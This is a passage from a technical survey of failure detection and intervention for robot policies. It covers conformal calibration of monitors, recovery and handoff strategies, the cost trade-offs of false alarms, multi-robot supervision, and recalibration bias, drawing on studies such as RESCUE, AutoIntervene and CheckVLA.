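For a robot arm, this design works like FIPER's AND rule. Sinha and colleagues set their threshold at the 95th percentile of single observations, which gives no guarantee per flight. With a conformal threshold for whole episodes, the fast score's limit on false calls would also hold for the pair. The builder could set a loose limit, because a false call only triggers a query and perhaps a pause. If the limit were 20% and the model dismissed nine in ten false calls, about 2% of successful episodes would end in an alarm.

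If a fast score decides when to call the vision-language model, the model cannot catch failures that the score misses. With STAC as the trigger on Cover Object, the pair could detect at most 12% of failures, compared with 88% when both run in parallel. An observation score would be a better trigger for steady failures, but it may call the model constantly in new surroundings. In a simulated driving test, Sinha and colleagues used image features from CLIP as the fast score. When the stored normal images came from other routes, the share of harmless scenes it flagged rose from 5% to 57%.

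### Calibrating an overconfident judge

Joint calibration needs a confidence score from the model, and vision-language models are often overconfident. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this problem in a monitor that runs before the robot moves. The policy proposes ten action sequences, and a world model predicts the outcome of each. One Gemini model describes the predicted outcomes in words. Another assigns a probability to each description, based on how well it fits the instruction, and to the option "none of the above".

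Suppose a user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten proposals use the right-hand hole. The model tends to choose that hole confidently, although the user may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it first list the possible meanings θ of the instruction, and then compute

P(option) = Σ P(option | θ) P(θ),

summed over the meanings. If the model thinks that the user is right-handed with a probability of 80%, the right-hand hole gets 0.8 and "none of the above" gets 0.2.

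The monitor then uses conformal prediction to select which options to keep. In each calibration episode, people mark every correct option at each decision. The episode's score is 1 minus the lowest probability the model gave to any correct option in that episode. If q is the conformal quantile of these scores, the monitor keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. With q = 0.85, it would keep both options in the example.

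If one action is left, the robot carries it out. If several options are left, it asks the user, and if only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to take over. Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 cases, aiming for the kept options to include all the correct ones at least 85% of the time. The guarantee assumes that the world model and the descriptions are accurate.

With ambiguous instructions, asking for clarification raised success from 25% to 55% in simulation, from 50% to 65% when a real robot sorted cups, and from 40% to 55% when it inserted blocks. Each figure comes from 20 trials. With clear instructions, success rose or fell by only five percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning, which helped Guardian and GPT-4, was less useful here because a model that reasoned before giving probabilities asked for clarification in nearly every case.

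This guarantee limits how often the monitor discards a correct option, not how often it interrupts a successful episode. But the same approach suits a progress monitor, because conformal prediction uses only the order of the scores. For example, a model that reports 99% confidence in all its correct answers and 97% in many of its wrong ones is poorly calibrated, but a 98% threshold could still separate those wrong answers from the correct ones.

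Agia and colleagues leave calibrating the two monitors together to future work, but the rank argument covers a simple version. The builder runs both monitors on n successful episodes, querying the vision-language model at fixed times. Each episode's score is its final STAC total, or infinity if the model reported a failure at any query. As before, the threshold is the k-th smallest score.

With 50 successes and a limit of 10%, k = 46. If the model wrongly rejected three of the successes, the threshold for STAC is the second-highest total among the other 47, and the pair's average false-alarm rate is at most 5/51, or 9.8%. If the model wrongly rejected five, the 46th smallest score is infinite, and no STAC threshold can meet the limit. The builder then needs a better model or prompt, or a model that outputs a probability instead of a verdict, with a threshold that can also be raised.

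The guarantee covers the pair only as the builder tested it. A new prompt, an extra query per episode or an update by the company that hosts the model can change the verdicts, and the builder then has to calibrate again. If the policy hasn't changed, the builder can reuse recorded episodes instead of running the robot again.

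## What happens after the alarm: stopping, recovering or calling a person

An alarm is useful only if the robot has something better to do than carry on. It can stop, go back and try again, switch to another plan or controller, or wait for a person. Some of these responses take much more time or human attention than others, so the best false-alarm rate for one can be much too high or too low for another.

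### Four responses and their costs

| Response | If the alarm is right | If it is false | If it is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and reset | saves the rest of a failing attempt | discards an attempt that would have succeeded | saves little time |
| Go back and retry | may turn a failure into a success | repeats some of the work | objects may have fallen or broken |
| New plan or controller | may correct the mistake on the spot | may disturb a good plan | has to start from a worse position |
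| Call a person | often rescues the task | wastes the person's time | may leave nothing to rescue |

In *Rewind-IL*, Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026) developed a way for a robot to retry part of a task. Before deployment, a vision-language model picks out states in the demonstrations where the robot has clearly finished a stage, such as just after a grasp. During an episode, the monitor tracks which of these states the robot passed most recently. After an alarm, the robot moves its arm straight back to that position, discards its old plan and starts again from there. The direct path was safe in their tests because nothing stood in the way. In a cluttered space, they suggest retracing the robot's recent motion or using a motion planner.

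In *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), the robot returns to an earlier position while a person restores the scene, because moving the arm back does not undo a spill, such as a tipped cup of marbles. Some mistakes cannot be corrected even when a person is supervising. In *Mulligan* (2026), operators supervised every episode and could take over at any time. They and the robot completed 98% of 1,009 episodes, but they could not recover one in which an object fell off the table.

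Re-planning is often the response that takes the least effort. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to predict what the camera images should look like if the current actions are working. If the real images differ too much from the prediction, the policy rewrites the rest of its action chunk. The robot keeps moving during this computation, so only the later actions can change. On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the system succeeded in 36.1% of episodes, against 27.6% for a policy that re-planned about as often but at fixed intervals. Better timing accounted for 3.9 points of the 8.5-point gain. The rest came from adjusting how closely the new plan follows the old one and from a memory of earlier images.

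Liu and colleagues point out that their conformal threshold limits only the first unnecessary intervention in an episode. After that, the robot is on a path that is not in the calibration episodes. The same applies to any monitor calibrated on uninterrupted episodes, so a builder who allows several retries has to test separately how often false alarms recur.

### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping a robot after an alarm can itself cause an accident. If an arm freezes while tilting a pan of hot oil, the oil keeps pouring. An arm that stops with a heavy box overhead has to keep holding it, and its grip may weaken. Cutting the power could be worse if the gripper needs power to stay closed. A drone cannot simply stop either, so Sinha and colleagues had theirs keep a path open to a landing site.

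For such tasks, the builder has to choose a safe final state for each stage, such as the pan set down level. The robot needs enough time and control to reach that state, so the alarm has to come earlier than one that only stops the robot. A policy that has just been judged unreliable may be a poor choice for this manoeuvre. A simple scripted controller could do it instead, but a script that opens the gripper is safe only if there is something underneath the object.

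### When an alarm is worth acting on

Let q be the probability that the episode will fail if the robot carries on, given what the monitor has seen. Let G be the average loss that the response avoids in a failing episode, minus the cost of the response, and let H be the average cost of interrupting a successful one. Acting is worthwhile if

qG > (1 − q)H, or equivalently q > H/(G + H).

A late alarm lowers G because less can be saved.

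Suppose a failure wastes 30 minutes of work. A retry takes half a minute and rescues half of all failing episodes, so G = 15 − 0.5 = 14.5 minutes and H = 0.5 minutes. A technician's visit takes 15 minutes and rescues 90% of failing episodes, so G = 27 − 15 = 12 minutes and H = 15 minutes. The retry is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 3.3%, but the visit is worthwhile only if it is above 56%.

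The builder can use the same costs to choose a false-alarm rate. With π as the share of episodes that fail, D as the detection rate and F as the false-alarm rate, the average saving per episode is

πDG − (1 − π)FH.

The next table applies this to 1,000 episodes, of which 100 would fail. The detection rates are invented.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Minutes saved by retries | Minutes saved by visits |
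|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 576 | 345 |
| 5% | 70% | 993 | 165 |
| 20% | 90% | 1,215 | −1,620 |
| 50% | 97% | 1,182 | −5,586 |

Of these four rates, 20% is best for retries and 1% for visits. Raising the rate from 1% to the customary 5% adds 30 correct alarms and 36 false ones. About 45% of the extra alarms are therefore correct, which is more than enough to justify a retry but not enough to justify a visit.

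*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule for success rates. If intervening rescues a share r of the tasks that would have failed and spoils a share d of those that would have succeeded, it helps only when the failure rate exceeds d/(r + d). The rule was tested on language-model agents, not physical robots. A critic model predicted the agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94, yet acting on its warnings lowered one agent's success rate at answering questions from 64% to between 35% and 39%.

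The warnings helped slightly in a simulated household where the agents nearly always failed. In a pilot test of 50 tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time. Intervening rescued 12% of its failures and spoiled 56% of its successes, so intervention would help overall only if the agent's failure rate was above 82%. In the full test, the best type of warning raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of this kind before deployment because the rates of rescued failures and spoiled successes depended more on the agent than on the critic's accuracy.

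### RESCUE's replayed interventions

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured in *RESCUE* how much an intervention could have helped at each point in an episode. They ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 for 1,562 simulated episodes from LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Plus, of which 262 failed. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy each time the policy planned, then restored 10,083 of these states and ran 128,340 new continuations, or branches, from them.

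In some branches the policy carried on, and in others the robot first followed a fixed recovery script. It froze, lowered the arm, opened the gripper if it was closed, and backed away before the policy resumed. The original time limit still applied, and small random changes to the arm's actions made the branches differ. To check the method, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replayed 3,000 saved states, and the robot's joints followed the recorded path exactly every time.

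A state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of its success rate was at least 50%. With four branches, at least three had to succeed, and borderline states got 16 branches. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 episodes on LIBERO-Plus. Only 14 contained a state from which carrying on was likely to work, while 33 contained one from which the recovery script was likely to work. In 32 episodes, neither response was likely to work from any saved state. Many of these tasks were probably too hard for the policy from the start, so no alarm could have come early enough.

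The script did not always help. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its actions, 51 of 87 failures had a recoverable state when the policy carried on, compared with 41 when it used the script.

They also evaluated stopping and resetting by adding up the resets and time needed to complete a task, including new attempts. One reset counts as 1 unit, and the time for a typical successful episode counts as 0.1. A failed episode needs a reset whether or not the monitor stops it, so a correct alarm saves only the remaining time. Every failure ran to the limit of 220 steps, which counts as about 0.23 units for OpenVLA-OFT. A false alarm adds a reset and a new attempt, about 1.3 units in total, minus the time the interrupted episode would still have taken.

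With S as the average saving from a correct alarm and H as the cost of a false one, stopping is worthwhile only if

F < πDS/((1 − π)H).

OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7% of these episodes. For a monitor that flags every failure at the first step, the limit on the false-alarm rate is therefore (0.137 × 0.23)/(0.863 × 1.3), or about 2.8%. This limit rises to 3.3% only if false alarms come at the start of successful episodes that would have run almost to the time limit. For π0.5, the limit is 2.0% to 2.4%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, even this monitor would do more harm than good with either model.

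Real monitors need a lower false-alarm rate for their alarms to be worth acting on. One simple monitor counted how long the arm had gone without moving far. On OpenVLA-OFT it detected 88% of failures, but only at step 133 on average, so its false-alarm rate had to stay below 1.0%. The actual rate was 7.25%, although the threshold had been chosen for 5%. Acting on its alarms raised the cost per completed task by 0.084, or about 28%.

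Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared five measures of detection and timing with the monitors' actual effect on cost. The detection and timing measures favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but no monitor was clearly better than never intervening in any of the 15 cost comparisons. The comparisons overlap, so the results are not independent. The detection measures also overstated how well the monitors detected failures, because every failure lasted 220 steps and episode length alone separated failures perfectly from successes.

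Using the cheaper recovery script instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still gave no clear saving in the main tests. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose the thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response never raised an alarm on the test episodes. Monitoring was more useful when failures were common. With the weakened policy, a detector modelled on *SAFE* reduced costs in three of six tests, and saved the most where 34% of episodes failed.

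These results best support the case against stopping slow, harmless failures just to save time. The simulated failures caused no damage or injury, so a correct alarm could save at most a fraction of a reset. If an alarm prevented a burn or a broken machine, S would be far larger, and the alarm would be worth using even with many more false alarms.

### Handing control to a person and back

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) uses separate rules for handing control to a person and for returning it to the policy. Its monitor stores camera features and actions from the policy's training data. During an episode, it finds stored moments that look similar to the present one and compares the actions taken then with the policy's proposed actions. The proposal passes if the views are similar enough and the actions of both arms are close enough.

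While the policy is in control, the monitor searches only the current and upcoming stages of the task for a match, so it does not pick a similar-looking moment from the wrong stage. Control switches to the operator after two failed checks in a row, 0.2 seconds apart. While the operator is in control, the policy keeps proposing actions in the background, and the monitor compares them with every stage of the task, since the operator may have moved the task to a different stage. Control returns to the policy after two successful checks in a row.

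The thresholds come from six held-out demonstrations. While the policy is in control, a proposal fails if its visual similarity is in the lowest 5% of the demonstration scores or its action distance is in the highest 5%. For the policy to regain control, a proposal has to avoid the worst 30% on both measures. This gap helps prevent control from switching rapidly back and forth. The percentages apply to single checks, so they do not limit false alarms per episode.

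Tang and Zhi tested the handoffs on a robot opening a box. For each method, they moved the box by 5 cm in ten runs, so that the policy missed the lid, and left it in place in ten others.

| Method | Failures handed to the operator | Handovers that were justified | Correct returns to the policy | Normal runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
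| RND-DAgger, short recovery check | 80% | 16% | 0% | 90% |
| RND-DAgger, long recovery check | 80% | 16% | 75% | 90% |

The third and fourth columns cover only runs with a moved box, and correct returns are a share of the justified handovers. LazyDAgger never returned control because it compares the policy's actions with the operator's, and these still differed during the recovery. RND-DAgger uses the same novelty threshold to call the operator and to return control, so a small rise in novelty after a return could hand control straight back to the operator. Requiring a longer period of normal scores delayed the return but did not stop the switching.

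AutoIntervene's perfect result comes from one task and one kind of disturbance. It interrupted none of the ten normal runs, but ten runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 31%. A handover also counted as timely up to three seconds after the failed grasp, which would be too late if the robot had dropped a glass.

Tang and Zhi then retrained the policies on the operators' corrections. After two rounds on seven tasks, average success rose from 31% to 80%, compared with 69% when operators decided for themselves when to switch. The automatic system also needed less operator control, averaging 123 seconds per task instead of 180.

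### One person and several robots

Operators do not always improve on the policy, and how much they help depends on who they are. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised simulated robots, and their corrections were better than the robot's own action in 52% to 70% of cases. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices intervened early, while experts waited until the robot met an obstacle and then guided it more effectively.

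Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a monitor to predict whether help would be useful, not just whether the robot was stuck. Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking the objects it had identified. Each person did three 10-minute sessions.

| Alerts | Area explored | Alerts per session | Alerts followed by help and progress | Workload score |
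|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 569 m² | – | – | 51.5 |
| Fixed rules for a stuck or slow robot | 596 m² | 17.0 | 47% | 43.8 |
| Learned | 678 m² | 10.7 | 63% | 39.5 |

Even the fixed rules lowered the average workload score, because people no longer had to watch the robot constantly. People did not trust the learned alerts more than the fixed ones, and the ten-minute sessions were too short to show whether people would start to ignore the alerts. The robot might have made progress after an alert even without help, so Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 states in simulation with and without a simulated person's help. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with help.

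One person can supervise several robots if few of them need help at once. ARMADA puts requests in a queue and sends the oldest to an idle operator. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervise twelve robots. One walks among them, requesting takeovers and resetting scenes, while the other controls robots remotely. The remote operator can stay at the controls, but the person on the floor still watches for failures.

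*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from tests of one robot that ten robots would keep an operator busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. These averages don't include the time robots spend waiting for the operator. At 30.8%, each robot needs help about 3.1% of the time. If the robots need help independently, then when one raises an alarm, there is about a 25% chance that at least one of the other nine already needs help, so each robot has to be able to wait safely.

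False alarms can take up much of an operator's time. If twelve robots each attempt 20 short tasks an hour and nearly always succeed, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 12 false alarms an hour. At two minutes each, they take up 24 minutes of that hour. The operator may lose more time than this, because they also have to get back into the work that each alarm interrupted.

Evidence on alarm fatigue comes mainly from hospitals. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that staff override or disable systems that give too many unspecific alerts. In a live hospital test described in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, 60% of a new system's red alerts were correct, compared with 16% for the standard warning score, but the standard score caught more of the deteriorating patients. A robot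 failure detector that catches more failures but raises more false alarms could lose that advantage if its operator starts to ignore alarms.

### The outcomes that interventions hide

If a person takes over after an alarm, nobody finds out whether the policy would have succeeded alone. This biases any later recalibration. Suppose a monitor interrupts the highest-scoring 5% of episodes that would have succeeded, and the builder recalibrates on the uninterrupted successes. These all scored below the old threshold, so a new 5% threshold will be lower. If the builder repeats this with fresh episodes, the tenth threshold will interrupt 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of the episodes that would have succeeded.

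Counting every rescued episode as a success causes a different error, because correct alarms then look false. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in medicine. In records from a London hospital, a patient's haemoglobin level predicted death within 24 hours no better than chance, while age predicted it much better. Low haemoglobin can signal a dangerous but treatable condition, and successful treatment weakens the link between low haemoglobin and death. A robot monitor that detects only easily corrected mistakes could look useless for the same reason.

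One remedy is to ignore some alarms at random. If the robot carries on after one alarm in ten, each success among those episodes can count as ten in the recalibration. If 50 alarms were false, the builder would see only about five of those episodes succeed, so the estimate would be noisy.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, use similar weights for robots that learn the correct action only when they ask or when a person steps in. Each time this happens, they update the threshold by

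η_new = η + (γ/p)(e − a),

where p is the probability of receiving the correct action at that step, e is 1 if the prediction was wrong by more than the threshold and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. An answer that had a 10% chance of arriving therefore moves the threshold ten times as far as one that was certain to arrive. The method fails if the robot stops after every alarm, because p is then zero exactly where the builder needs the information.

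Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) note in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that randomly withholding medical alerts can put patients at risk. Ignoring a robot's alarm is reasonable when the robot might fold a towel badly, but not when it is carrying hot oil. For dangerous tasks, the builder can instead replay saved states in a simulator, as in RESCUE, if the simulator reproduces the real failures well enough. Liu and colleagues calibrate CheckVLA on runs in which the monitor computes its scores but never intervenes. The builder can then see how every run ends, but has to repeat such runs whenever the policy or its surroundings change.
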